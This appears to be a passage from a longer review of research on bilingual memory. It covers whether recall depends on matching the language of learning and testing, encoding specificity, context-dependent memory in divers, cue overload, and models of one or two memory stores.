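Vander Beken and Brysbaert (2017), in *Studying texts in a second language*, measured how much a weaker second language can lower scores even when the languages of learning and testing match. They gave 195 Dutch-speaking psychology students at Ghent University in Belgium two short texts, one about the Sun and one about sea otters. Half of the students read and answered in Dutch, and the other half did so in English, which they spoke reasonably well but not as well as Dutch. The students studied each text for seven minutes, spent two minutes on an unrelated task with blocks, and then took a test. For one text they wrote down everything they could remember, and for the other they marked statements as true or false.

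In free recall, students working in Dutch reproduced 56% of the ideas in the text, and those working in English reproduced 44%. The markers ignored mistakes in spelling and grammar. The text and the test were always in the same language, so a mismatch between the two can't have caused any of this 12-point gap. A researcher who taught people only in their first language and then tested them in both could easily mistake a gap like this for an effect of mismatch.

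The two groups did equally well on the true-or-false test, each getting about 80% correct. Vander Beken and Brysbaert conclude that the students understood the English text as well as the Dutch one. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, at least some of what the English group failed to write down was available, and the test statements provided the cues that made it accessible. The statements were an imperfect measure of storage because half of any guesses would be right, but correcting for guessing did not change the result.

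Experiments can separate the two costs if they include every combination of languages. Suppose that learning in the weaker language lowers a person's score by *a* points, being tested in the weaker language lowers it by *b*, and changing languages lowers it by *m*. If these costs simply add up, the results should look like this:

| Language of learning | Language of the test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
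| Stronger | Stronger | 0 |
| Weaker | Weaker | *a* + *b* |
| Stronger | Weaker | *b* + *m* |
| Weaker | Stronger | *a* + *m* |

The two matched conditions together lose *a* + *b*, and the two mismatched conditions together lose *a* + *b* + 2*m*. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly *m*, however weak the second language is. Bilgin and colleagues' design includes all four conditions, which is a large part of its value.

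The same reasoning applies to Marian and Kaushanskaya's response times. When a question had many possible answers and the first one people gave was something they had learned in Mandarin, they took 5.0 seconds to answer in Mandarin and 8.8 seconds in English. In the table, this 3.8-second delay is *b* + *m*. Answers learned in English took about 4.2 seconds in either language, so *b* and *m* must be roughly equal. On these assumptions, about half of the delay came from the mismatch and half from having to work in English. The estimate is rough because people gave few answers in Mandarin that they had learned in English, but it suggests that neither effect alone explains the whole delay.

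*Studying texts in a non-native language*, a follow-up to the Ghent experiment, added a condition in which students read in their second language and answered in their first. If students had done worse only because they struggled to express themselves in the second language, answering in the first should have removed the disadvantage. The researchers instead traced the disadvantage in free recall to reading the text in the second language. When they used a new pair of texts and replaced free recall with short questions, the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

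Fernandez-Duque and colleagues cite this follow-up for their view that being tested in a weak language can hurt more than matching helps, but the researchers who ran it concluded that the disadvantage came from learning in the weak language. The study also can't rule out a benefit of matching, because no group learned in the first language and answered in the second. Without that group, a disadvantage from writing in the weaker language (*b*) could cancel out a benefit of matching (*m*), and the researchers would see neither.

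Two earlier studies that Vander Beken and Brysbaert review found no clear benefit from recalling a text in the language it was read in. Chen and Donin (1997) asked 36 Chinese-English bilinguals to recall a short biology text. Those who read it in their second language seemed to recall it slightly better in their first, but no difference between the conditions was reliable. Donin, Graves and Goyette (2004) had 16 Canadian army officers read texts in English, their first language, or in French, and retell them in English. The officers spent longer on the French texts but recalled them just as accurately. The extra time may have made up for the change of language. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

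### Which bilinguals show the effect?

Marian and Fausey found the effect only in balanced bilinguals. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues attribute this to how much language stands out as a cue. For people equally good at both languages, a change of language may be the main difference between learning and testing. For other bilinguals, the change also makes the task easier or harder, so language is just one of several differences.

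The other experiments don't fit this explanation well. Bilgin and colleagues found that the benefit of matching did not depend on how well their participants knew English. Marian and Kaushanskaya's participants were much stronger in Mandarin than in English, yet they showed large effects on many-answer and two-answer questions. The researchers found no difference between participants whose two languages were close in proficiency and those who were clearly better in Mandarin.

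Fernandez-Duque and colleagues nevertheless list Bilgin's experiment among the evidence that the effect is stronger in balanced bilinguals. They describe its participants as highly proficient in both languages. If so, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an experiment whose participants all speak good English is unlikely to show what happens when people speak it badly. Marian and Kaushanskaya make a similar point about their own sample. Even then, Bilgin's result would only be compatible with a role for proficiency, not evidence for one.

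For now, the claim that only balanced bilinguals show the effect looks too strong. Low proficiency can hide a benefit of matching if an experiment lacks some of the four conditions, and it can stop people from taking in the material. It is still unclear whether low proficiency also weakens the benefit itself. To find out, researchers would need to recruit people with a wide range of proficiency and test each person in every combination of languages.

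### Numbers and arithmetic

Both anecdotes from Fernandez-Duque's group, about a telephone number and the multiplication table, involve numbers that a child learns as a string of words. There is some evidence that exact numbers are a special case.

In *Language and Number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian-English bilinguals new material in each language and then tested them on it in both. Some items involved exact numbers, either in sums or in facts about history and geography. Others required only an approximate number or no number. Participants retrieved exact numbers more efficiently in the language in which they had learned them, but they retrieved approximate numbers and non-numerical facts equally well in either language.

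This weakens any general claim that people recall facts better in the language they learned them in. The facts without numbers each had a single answer and had been learned in a known language, much like the facts Marian and Fausey taught, but matching the language of recall to the language of learning did not help. The result also makes telephone numbers a poor model for the rest of what a person knows. Someone can remember what Hawaii is without remembering a sentence about it, but a telephone number is hard to remember without the names of the digits or an image of them.

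Multilingual people prefer to do arithmetic in the language they used at school, which leads Vander Beken and Brysbaert to suggest that people store counting and the addition and multiplication tables in a particular language.

Kempert and colleagues (2011), Saalbach and colleagues (2013) and Volmer and colleagues (2018) found evidence that students do worse at mathematics after a change of language. Kempert's group found that students with high proficiency in both languages gained the most from matching, which supports Marian and Fausey's side of the dispute. Van Rinsveld and colleagues (2016) found that bilingual students generally solve problems better in their native language, so here too, students who switch languages may be switching to their weaker one.

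A slower answer in arithmetic may have causes other than memory. The student has to understand the problem before solving it, and number words vary between languages. German speakers say the units before the tens, so 21 is "one-and-twenty". A student who can't recall 7 × 8 in English may work it out by adding, or recite the table silently in Spanish and translate the result. Both methods take longer but still give 56. The delays from switching languages therefore show that part of arithmetic depends on language, but not that a student believes different things about numbers in each language.

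### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Some of the disagreement over accuracy may be due to small samples. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and any effect it does find may not replicate.

Vander Beken and Brysbaert calculated that they needed 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which they treat as the smallest difference of practical importance. Bilgin and colleagues had about 68 people in their matched groups combined and the same number in their mismatched groups. Studies that test each person in both languages, as Marian and Kaushanskaya did, can use fewer people, but 20 is still a small number for deciding whether an effect is absent.

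Few researchers in this field have preregistered their experiments by publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. Without preregistration, a researcher can measure accuracy, speed, errors and several kinds of proficiency, then emphasise whichever shows an effect. Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information*, show that a larger, preregistered study is feasible. They recruited Spanish-English bilinguals online and analysed the results of 177. Participants listened to short stories and conversations, then retold them. They recalled details better when the speaker had switched from English to Spanish mid-sentence.

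That experiment did not test whether matching the languages of listening and retelling helps recall, since participants could retell the stories in either language or both. Salig and colleagues think the switches drew listeners' attention to what came next. Their result complicates research on language and memory, because it shows that language can change what people take in as well as what they later retrieve.

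Researchers can mean different things by "matching languages." In *Lengua y congruencia lingüística afectan el desempeño en tareas de memoria verbal*, Sarli, Caputo and Justel (2026) showed 80 teenagers at a bilingual school in Argentina a scene from *101 Dalmatians* in Spanish or English. The teenagers then studied a list of related words in one of the two languages. Those who had both the scene and the list in Spanish, their first language, did better on immediate tests, but having both in English brought no such advantage. The match was between the film and the words, both of which came before the test, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the idea that people recall more in the language they learned in.

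Nobody appears to have combined the experiments on factual recall in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The closest work is *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals* (2024), a University of New Brunswick dissertation. It pools 63 samples with 6,693 participants, whom researchers had assigned to do a task related to culture in one language or the other. Participants' responses moved towards the norms of the culture associated with the language by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. This shift may help explain why people asked in Mandarin name Mao's statue, but it doesn't show whether they forget facts such as the capital of Illinois.

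The main experiments are also not fully independent of one another, because Viorica Marian co-authored the studies with Neisser, Fausey and Kaushanskaya, as well as the review by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. This makes independent work like Bilgin's more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the results.

Marian and Kaushanskaya gave each person one set of questions in Mandarin and a different set in English, and Bilgin and colleagues had each person recall the stories in only one language. These usual designs measure how well people do on average in each condition. Even with a larger sample, they can't show whether a particular person who missed a fact in one language would have produced it in the other, as happens with the telephone number and when testers ask a model the same question in both languages. Spelke and Tsivkin did test the same people on the same items in both languages,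 and the disadvantage they found was confined to exact numbers.

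## Why would the language of a question change what is recalled?

Language is usually thought to act as a cue. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues call the encoding specificity principle the most established explanation of language-dependent memory. It holds that a cue helps people remember to the extent that it matches what they stored when they formed the memory. The main evidence for the principle comes from people learning lists of words in a single language, which is very different from recalling a Russian childhood or the capital of Sichuan.

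### Recalling a word without recognising it

The principle grew out of a dispute about whether a word's strong associates always help people recall it. "White", for example, often makes people think of "black". Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, argued that even such a strong associate helps someone recall a word from a list only if they connected the two while studying.

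In one experiment, students studied lists of 24 words, each next to a weakly related cue, such as BLACK next to "train". When they saw the weak cues again at the test, they recalled an average of 18.3 words per list. The researchers then switched without warning to strong cues, such as "white" for BLACK. Recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 that students managed without any cues. For other groups, who had studied the words on their own, the strong cues raised recall from 11 words to more than 16. The strong cues were the same for everyone, so whether they helped must have depended on how the students had studied the words.

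Tulving and Thomson reported a stranger result in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure, which had four stages:

1. People studied pairs such as "whisky" and WATER, knowing that they would have to remember the word in capitals.
2. They saw a new word that was strongly related to the one in capitals, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it made them think of. These often included "water".
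3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they had studied in capitals.
4. They saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

At the third stage, people recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written down, but at the fourth they recalled 63% of the studied words. Someone could fail to recognise "water" in their own handwriting as a word they had just studied, and then recall it when they saw "whisky".

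Tulving and Thomson proposed that "whisky" had led people to encode water as something to drink, while "lake" made them think of it as something to swim in. The memory was still available, but the word "water" in the wrong sense did not make it accessible. This matters for bilinguals because if the same word can fail as a cue when it is understood differently, so can an accurate translation of a question.

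### Is the principle circular?

Critics complain that no result could count against the principle. Simply Psychology's *Context and State-Dependent Memory* explains that when recall fails, it is hard to tell whether the information was never stored or the cue was wrong. A researcher who infers what people encoded from which cues later succeed can explain any outcome.

In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, strong cues raised recall from 10.7 words to 13.9 even though students had studied the words with weak ones. Their hypothesis predicted no gain. They suggested that some students had ignored the weak cues and encoded the words in the ordinary way. On its own, this would be an excuse, but it led to a new prediction that the gain should disappear if students learned to rely on the weak cues. They tested this in their second experiment, and recall fell to 5.5 words. A third experiment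 mixed weak and strong cues within each list to check that the sudden switch in cues hadn't just confused people. They report that all three experiments support the hypothesis.

Another reply is to measure the match before testing anyone's memory. In Tulving and Thomson's experiment, people recognised some words, such as "queen", more than half the time, but never recognised others, such as "cold". Hannon and Craik suspected that the words people recognised more often had kept the same sense throughout. They had independent judges rate whether the words in each pair were similar in meaning, like "female" and "woman", or contrasting, like "man" and "woman". They predicted that people would recognise a word more often if it appeared in the same kind of pair both times.

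In their first experiment, recognition was fairly high when both pairs were similar (46%) or both were contrasting (53%), and lower when a contrasting pair came first and a similar one second (32%). They had not predicted that it would also be 46% in the reverse order. They concluded that recognition also depended on how much meaning the first pair had conveyed. So a prediction based on the principle can fail when researchers measure the match independently.

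The charge is weaker in research on bilinguals, because an experimenter can choose the language of learning. If asking in that same language then fails to help, as happened with the non-numerical facts that Spelke and Tsivkin taught, the result counts against language as a cue for that material. The charge applies again when researchers explain the failure afterwards. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that language stands out less as a cue for people who are much better at one of their languages. That may be true, but testing it would require measuring how much language stands out separately from how much it helps recall.

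### Divers in Scotland and in a swimming pool

The idea that surroundings can act as cues owes much of its fame to Godden and Baddeley (1975). They had 16 divers listen to lists of words on land or underwater near Oban in Scotland, then write down what they remembered in the same place or the other one. Vaia's *Cue Dependent Forgetting* gives the average number of words recalled:

| Place of learning | Recall on land | Recall underwater |
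|---|---|---|
| Land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

This design has all four combinations, so the method used above for two languages also works here. Recall averaged 12.45 words in the matched conditions and 8.5 in the mismatched ones, so a mismatch reduced recall by about four words, separate from any effect of working underwater.

Murre repeated the experiment with 16 divers in Amsterdam (*The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, 2021) and found no reliable benefit from recalling words where they were learned. Divers who had learned words underwater recalled more of them on land than underwater, the opposite of the original result. Murre corrected the statistical analysis in a 2022 addendum and reached the same conclusion. FORRT's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt.

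Murre's divers were in a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, with a television crew filming, while the original divers went down about seven metres in cold open water. The pool and its edge may not have differed enough to affect recall. Murre's divers also completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half instead of four days, so words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones.

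The size of the original effect is another reason for caution. Murre estimates it at 2.7 standard deviations or more, whereas psychologists normally call 0.8 large. Most effects of place are far smaller. Smith and Vela's 2001 meta-analysis found them reliable overall, and Murre gives about 0.25 as a typical size for free recall. A newer meta-analysis, *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory*, combined 33 studies with 2,177 participants and found an average benefit of 0.32, with no difference between age groups. With only 16 divers, Murre could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the failed replication is good evidence only against a huge effect.

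If language were just another part of the surroundings, its effect would probably be small too. Detecting a difference of 0.32 would take about 155 people per group by the calculation Vander Beken and Brysbaert used, more than twice as many as Bilgin and colleagues had in either group they compared. The much larger effects on Marian and Kaushanskaya's two-answer and many-answer questions suggest that language affected recall there more than a room or a swimming pool does.

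Surroundings also matter less when people rely on other cues during learning or at the test, as Smith and Vela found. According to Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory*, Godden and Baddeley found no effect in 1980 when divers only had to recognise words, although Murre notes that later studies have sometimes found one. A factual question is a strong cue. Someone asked for the capital of Sichuan may not need the language as a further cue, but someone asked for any event connected with "summer" has little else to guide them.

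Changing places might also harm memory by disrupting people, even without a mismatch. Smith, Glenberg and Bjork (1978), in *Environmental context and human memory*, separated disruption from mismatch and still found that people given cues recalled more in a matching environment. Godden and Baddeley checked for disruption by having some divers leave the place where they had learned the words and come back before the test, which did no noticeable harm. Bilgin's mismatched groups also had to switch languages halfway through, so a similar check would help with language. Researchers could have people read a story in Turkish, do an unrelated task in English, and then recall the story in Turkish.

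### Surroundings, wording or state of mind?

A language can be part of a situation in at least three ways. It can be part of the surroundings, like the Russian spoken in a Moscow kitchen. It can provide the words of the cue, as when someone hears "casa" instead of "house". It can also be part of a bilingual's state of mind, if they think or feel differently in Spanish than in English.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compare language to surroundings and to internal states. They cite experiments in which people who had learned something while drunk remembered it more easily when drunk again, and others in which being in the same mood helped.

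The evidence is clearest for the role of wording. In Marian and Neisser's second experiment, English prompts brought back more English memories even when the conversation stayed in Russian. This role is also the closest to the original research on encoding specificity. A Russian word and its English translation may emphasise different sides of an idea, just as "whisky" and "lake" emphasise different sides of water.

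But the interview language mattered even when the prompt words were in the same language, so wording can't be the whole explanation. The effect could have come from the students' surroundings or their state of mind. They both heard and spoke the interview language, so the experiment can't separate the two. Researchers could do so by having bilinguals work silently in one language while people around them talk in the other.

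Language can also affect memory whether or not the languages of learning and recall match. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard an English word, such as "clock", and had to find the object in a display. Those who knew Spanish well later had better memory for objects whose Spanish names sounded like the English word, such as a nail ("clavo"), apparently because they had looked at them for longer. Grammar may have a similar influence. English speakers usually put the manner of a movement in the verb ("leaped onto the court"), whereas Spanish speakers often use a verb meaning "entered" and may not mention the leap. In a study by Filipović (2022), Spanish speakers were worse at recognising how people had moved. These effects change what people take in, so on their own they can't explain why someone recalls an existing memory in one language but not the other.

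### Why a match is not enough

The more memories a cue is linked to, the less it helps a person recall any one of them. Psychologists call this cue overload. For example, Russian may match the language of a person's memory of a particular birthday in Moscow, but hearing it does little to help them recall that birthday if they did everything in Russian for 14 years.

In *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, Nairne (2002) argues that a match between encoding and retrieval usually goes along with better recall but doesn't cause it. In Nairne's view, recall depends on how well a cue distinguishes the memory a person wants from the alternatives. Increasing the match can therefore improve recall, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

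In *Memory as Discrimination*, Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012) tested the claim that a closer match between learning and test can make remembering harder. In a typical experiment, people learned four targets, such as nonsense syllables, each with three cues, such as geometric shapes. Some cues went with one target and others with two. Participants then had to identify the right target from one or more of its cues. Adding a cue that two targets shared made the test more like what people had learned, but it could slow them down because it also pointed to the wrong target.

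People also recall more with cues they made up themselves. Wheeler and Gabbert (2017), in *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, review experiments in which people thought of three cues for each of up to 600 words. They recalled around 90% of the words when they saw their own cues immediately afterwards, but only 17% with three cues that someone else had produced. People's own cues match what they were thinking at the time and tend to be peculiar enough to fit just one word.

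A language is a less specific cue by comparison, since it is linked to thousands of memories. According to *Context Size and Set Size Effects*, adding a context linked to many memories can even impair recall. Language can still help when combined with a more specific cue. The word "birthday" narrows the search to birthdays, and being asked in Russian then makes those in Moscow more likely to come to mind than those in New York.

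Schroeder offers a similar explanation for why bilinguals remembered shapes better when the language changed between lists. Earlier lists usually interfere with memory for later ones, and the change would have made the lists easier to tell apart. Changing the language in the middle of a list did not help.

A matching context can also produce false memories, because it favours whatever goes with the context, whether or not it is correct. *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words* reports that restoring the context in which people studied lists of related words made them more likely to recognise the studied words, but also more likely to "recognise" related words that had not been on the lists.

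### A worked example with two statues

Poirier and colleagues express the idea in a simple rule. The chance that a person recalls a particular memory is the strength of its link to the cue, divided by the total strength of all the candidates:

chance of recalling A = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B + …)

Suppose a speaker of Mandarin and English has to name a statue of someone with a raised arm. They learned about the Statue of Liberty in English and a statue of Mao in Mandarin. Both fit the description equally well, so each memory starts with a strength of 1. Suppose also that asking the question in the language in which a memory was learned multiplies that memory's strength by 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

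| Question | Asked in | Strengths | Chance of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a statue | English | Liberty 3, Mao 1 | Liberty .75, Mao .25 |
| Name a statue | Mandarin | Liberty 1, Mao 3 | Liberty .25, Mao .75 |
| Capital of Sichuan | Mandarin | Chengdu 3 | Chengdu 1 |
| Capital of Sichuan | English | Chengdu 1 | Chengdu 1 |

When two answers compete, changing the language of the question reverses which one is more likely to be recalled, and by the same odds. A threefold boost from the matching language makes no difference if there is only one candidate, because its share of the total strength is 1 with the boost (3 ÷ 3) or without it (1 ÷ 1). Marian and Kaushanskaya found much the same difference between questions with two answers and questions with one.

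Under the same rule, a match does not help if it strengthens both answers equally. If the person had learned about both statues in English, an English question would give each a strength of 3, and the chance of recalling the right one would stay at .5. If an extra cue doubled the strength of the right answer but quadrupled that of the wrong one, the chance would fall from .5 to .33.

Real bilinguals were less symmetrical than the example. When asked in Mandarin, they gave answers learned in Mandarin 72% of the time, compared with 49% when asked in English. The rule can reproduce these figures if answers learned in Mandarin start out about 1.6 times as strong as the others and a language match multiplies strength by about 1.6. This doesn't test the rule, since two adjustable numbers can always fit two results like these, but it suggests that a language match had a smaller effect than the threefold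 boost in the example.

A question with one correct answer can still bring several answers to mind. A person asked for the capital of Illinois may think of both Springfield, which is right, and Chicago, which is wrong. If they learned about Springfield in English and Chicago in Mandarin, then with the numbers from the example, they have a 75% chance of being right in English and 25% in Mandarin. They could contradict themselves without any change in what they have stored. The weak effect on accuracy in Marian and Kaushanskaya's experiment suggests that language seldom determined whether people gave the right answer for the facts tested.

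### Blank answers and slow answers

The rule assumes that something always comes to mind. If there is only one candidate, its chance of being recalled is 1 even if its link to the cue is extremely weak. The rule therefore can't describe the person from Moldova, who struggles to produce any number in English, or explain omission errors in general.

A simple repair is to treat "nothing comes to mind" as another candidate, with a fixed strength of 1. A newly learned fact with a strength of 1 would then have a 75% chance of recall with a language match (3 ÷ 4) and a 50% chance without one (1 ÷ 2). For a familiar fact with a strength of 20, the chances would be 98% and 95%. This would fit both Marian and Fausey's finding that matching helped balanced bilinguals recall newly taught facts and Marian and Kaushanskaya's finding that it made little difference for more familiar ones. These numbers are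 also invented, so they show only that the two results are compatible.

The rule also doesn't predict response times. Poirier and colleagues measured these because their participants had learned the material so well that they were nearly always right, and accuracy alone would not have shown the extra difficulty of choosing between targets. The possible delay on Marian and Kaushanskaya's single-answer questions hints that the language of a question may also make recall harder without reducing accuracy. When there is only one candidate, the rule predicts certain success in both languages and doesn't explain a delay.

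## Do bilinguals have one memory store or two?

In the statue example, everything the person had learned, in either language, was in a single memory store. An older theory holds that bilinguals have two stores, one for each language, and search the one that matches the language of the question. If this theory is right, bilinguals offer little support for the reply to the argument about models, because their different answers would come from different bodies of information.

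The theory goes back to *Languages in Contact* (1953), in which the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways bilinguals connect words with meanings. For example, a coordinate bilingual has separate meanings for the English word "book" and the Russian "kniga", while a compound bilingual has one meaning for both. A subordinate bilingual, typically someone still learning Russian, understands "kniga" only as a translation of "book".

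In 1954 the psychologists Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood tied the idea to how people learn their languages. On their account, someone who speaks one language at home and another at work would become a coordinate bilingual, because each set of words goes with different experiences. Someone who learns one language through the other at school would become a compound bilingual. Ervin and Osgood counted Weinreich's subordinate bilinguals as compound. By this reasoning, Marian and Neisser's students, who mostly learned Russian in one country and English in another, should lean towards the coordinate type.

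According to *Understanding bilingual memory* (French and Jacquet, 2004), Weinreich's distinction later grew into the more general question of whether bilinguals have one large store or two small ones. De Groot and Barry (1992) noticed in *The multilingual community* that the "separate store" and "shared store" models of their time closely resembled Weinreich's types under new labels. The new labels also widened the claim, because Weinreich was writing about the meanings of words, but a memory store might hold facts and events as well.

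### What each view predicts

Suppose someone learns in a Spanish lesson that a river floods every spring, and a friend later asks in English about the river. If each language had its own memory store, inaccessible from the other, the person could not answer. If there were a single store that kept no record of the language in which a fact was learned, they could answer as well as in Spanish, provided their English was good enough.

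The experiments described so far fit neither extreme. Bilgin's participants could still recall stories after a change of language, but less accurately. Defenders of two stores therefore have to add a connection between them, such as silently translating the question into Spanish and the answer back into English, while defenders of one store have to explain why recall is more accurate when the languages match.

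The psychologist Paul Kolers produced well-known evidence for both sides. In 1963 he asked bilinguals what came to mind when they heard words in their first language and in English. If both languages led to the same ideas, the responses in one language should have been translations of those in the other. They often were not, and Kolers concluded that people store their experiences separately in each language. The responses overlapped more for words that named concrete things than for abstract ones.

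People who respond twice to the same word in one language don't always give the same answer, so some of the difference between bilinguals' answers in their two languages would have appeared without any change of language. Research on children has the same problem. When bilingual children listed things such as animals in Spanish and in English, only about a third of the items appeared in both lists. The children didn't also make two lists in one language, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to language.

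Kolers's 1966 experiment instead supported a single store. People studied lists that mixed English and French, in which some words were repeated and others also appeared in translation. Seeing a word's translation improved recall about as much as seeing the same word twice. If each language had a separate store, each store would have received the translated word only once.

### One memory with a language tag

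A compromise between the two views is that people store the content once, with a language tag that marks which language it came in. Liepmann and Saegert proposed this in 1974, and Saegert, Hamayan and Ahmar extended it in 1975 with people who spoke several languages.

The proposal requires people to remember which language they heard or read something in, and they are often very good at it. MacLeod (1976), in *Bilingual Episodic Memory: Acquisition and Forgetting*, describes an experiment by Kintsch (1970) in which bilinguals saw a long series of words and had to say whether each one was old or new. When told to, they could count a word as old only if it reappeared in the same language, and they could equally well ignore the language.

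Kintsch's participants knew that language mattered, so MacLeod tested people who had no reason to memorise anything. MacLeod showed 32 speakers of English and French 20 words, half in each language, and asked a quick question about each one. Some participants said whether the word was English or French, and others said whether it named something living. They then took a surprise memory test. Of the 273 words they recalled, only three were in the wrong language. When they next saw each word beside its translation, they correctly circled the one they had seen about 95% of the time, and 93% of the time for words they had failed to recall.

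MacLeod used word pairs that look nothing alike, such as "spider" and "araignée", which made the test easier. *Emotional Content and Source Memory for Language* (Ferré, Comesaña and Guasch, 2019) used Catalan and Spanish words that are nearly the same, such as "mentida" and "mentira" (a lie). The participants were balanced bilinguals who had spoken both languages since early childhood. They saw 60 words, watched a cartoon for five and a half minutes, and then said whether each word had appeared in Catalan, in Spanish or not at all.

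Ferré and colleagues scored people's memory for the language in which they had seen each word by multiplying two proportions for Spanish, and did the same for Catalan. The first was how often people chose Spanish for words they had seen in Spanish, and the second was how often they were right when they chose Spanish. Someone who is right 70% of the time in both languages scores .7 × .7 = .49, while someone who guesses scores .25. Participants who had tried to memorise the language averaged .52, or about 72% correct. Another group, who had only read the words aloud without expecting a test, scored .57 for neutral words but .46 for unpleasant ones, or roughly 75% and 68% correct. In a third experiment, the language of pleasant words was also harder to remember than that of neutral ones. So people remember the language of a word without trying to, but less reliably when the word's form does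 little to indicate its language or its meaning attracts their attention.

Language also influences the order in which bilinguals recall words. After studying a list that mixes two languages, they tend to recall several words from one language in a row, a pattern Dalrymple-Alford and Aamiry examined in 1969. Bilinguals also group words by category, recalling animals together whatever the language. Two stores would explain the grouping by language but not the grouping by category. A single store would explain both if its contents carried several features, including language and category.

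### When people lose the tag

MacLeod's other experiment suggests that tags can disappear before the content does. Students of French learned to associate 20 two-digit numbers with words, ten in each language, until they made no mistakes. Five weeks later, 23 of them came back and recalled 36% of the words. The students had known they would need to remember the language of each word, and more than 90% of the words they recalled were in the right one.

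The more interesting words were the ones they had forgotten. MacLeod gave the students new words to learn with the same numbers, on the theory that any surviving trace of an old word would make a related new one easier to learn. Suppose a student had originally learned 48 with "flag" and could no longer recall it:

| New word for 48 | Relation to the forgotten word | Recalled after one more study trial |
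|---|---|---|
| flag | Same word | 70% |
| drapeau | Translation | 59% |
| shoe | New meaning, same language | 34% |
| soulier | New meaning, other language | 41% |

Keeping the old meaning helped considerably, even in translation, but keeping the old language made no reliable difference. Earlier experiments of this kind had found no such benefit from synonyms, such as "auto" for "car". MacLeod concluded that a word and its translation share one underlying concept, and that the language tag is gone by the time people can no longer recall the word. The conclusion about tags is less secure than the one about meaning, because the students recalled "flag" more often than "drapeau", and with only 23 of them the experiment could have missed a faint trace of the language.

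Language tags may be weaker for facts. MacLeod notes that people remember the language of whole sentences less accurately than that of single words, and they usually learn facts in sentences. Bilinguals also say they often can't remember which language they learned a fact in, though they may have come across it in the other language since.

### False memories that cross languages

Word lists that produce false memories can also test whether the stores are separate. If each language had a completely separate store, an English list such as "fountain, bridge, pool, boat" should not make people falsely remember the Spanish word "agua" (water).

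False memories often carry over from one language to another. *False memory in between-language conditions* reviews six studies in which the language changed between the list and the test. In one, 119 proficient speakers of English and Spanish falsely recognized words like "water" 87% of the time when they had studied the list in their first language, and 80% of the time when they had studied it in their second. The review finds a similar tendency in most of the studies that compared the two directions. This fits the earlier suggestion that first-language words bring related ideas to mind more readily.

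Two experiments with 90 Spanish students each show how a language tag can help people reject false memories. Students told to accept words they had studied in either language falsely accepted 48% of the missing words after lists in Spanish and 39% after lists in English. Another group, told to accept only words they had studied in the language of the test, falsely accepted 15% in both directions. This group had probably formed similar false memories, but could reject many of them by remembering that the list had been in the other language.

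Results like these rule out two isolated stores, but not two well-connected ones. A student who silently translated "bridge" and "boat" into Spanish while studying would have put related words into both stores. Silent translation could also explain Kolers's results with repeated words.

### Words, concepts and facts

Later theories largely replaced the choice between one store and two with layers. The best known, the revised hierarchical model published by Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart in 1994, has a separate set of words for each language and one shared set of concepts. First-language words have strong links to concepts. A beginner's second-language words connect mainly to their translations, so an English speaker starting French gets from "cheval" to the idea of a horse through the word "horse". Direct links to concepts develop as the person becomes more fluent. In this model, Weinreich's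 subordinate bilingualism is a stage that learners pass through on the way to compound bilingualism.

Kroll and Stewart supported the model with an experiment in which Dutch speakers translated lists of words to and from English. Grouping the words by meaning, with several fruits or several animals together, slowed translation from Dutch into English but not from English into Dutch. This would be expected if people go through concepts when translating into English but go directly from word to word when translating into Dutch.

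Separate layers also explain why experiments on single words seem to disagree. People decide faster that a string of letters is a word if they have already seen it, but having seen its translation usually doesn't help unless they translated it at the time. That task depends on a word's form, which differs between languages, whereas Kolers's 1966 recall task depended more on meaning.

Allan Paivio's dual coding theory instead divides memory into a verbal system for each language and a third system for images, all connected. Concrete words such as "table" call up much the same image in both languages, which may be why Kolers found more overlap for them. In an experiment by Paivio and Lambert (1981), bilinguals wrote down English words by naming pictures, translating from French or copying. They later recalled the words for pictures best, then the translated words, then the copied ones. Paivio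 and Lambert took this as evidence that a word and its translation leave separate memory traces, which together improve recall.

Neither theory was built to explain how people remember facts. "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" relates several concepts, and a bilingual could have one concept of a capital for both languages but still store facts about capitals separately in each. The simplest way to extend Kroll and Stewart's model is to put facts among the shared concepts. A person could then reach them from either language, though more easily from the stronger one. This predicts *a* and *b*, the effects of a weak language, but not *m*, the effect of a mismatch. To explain why matching helps even after allowing for proficiency, we would have to add something to the model, such as a tag.

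Paivio's theory allows more variety. A person might store a multiplication table as a string of Spanish words, the look of a city as an image, and many other facts in both ways. This fits Spelke and Tsivkin's finding that recall of exact numbers depended on the language of learning, while recall of other facts did not. The theory explains less well the general benefit that Bilgin found for stories, unless people store much of a story as words.

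Experiments with words may also underestimate how much memory for facts depends on language. *Dvikalbė prieiga prie paskirų ir suporuotų žodžių epizodinėje atmintyje* ("Bilingual access to single and paired words in episodic memory"), published in the Lithuanian journal *Psichologija*, reports four studies of bilingual recall. When people had learned a word together with a cue, they recalled it much better if the cue was repeated in the original language than if it was translated. The result was different for words learned singly. The proposed explanation is that learning two words together changes what each one means to the person, as "whisky" did for "water", and that this change is lost in translation. A fact is more like a pair of words than a single word, because a person has to remember how its parts go together.

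### Evidence from the brain

Some people with brain damage lose more of one language than the other. This suggests some separation, but a person who can no longer produce a word in Spanish may still know what it refers to.

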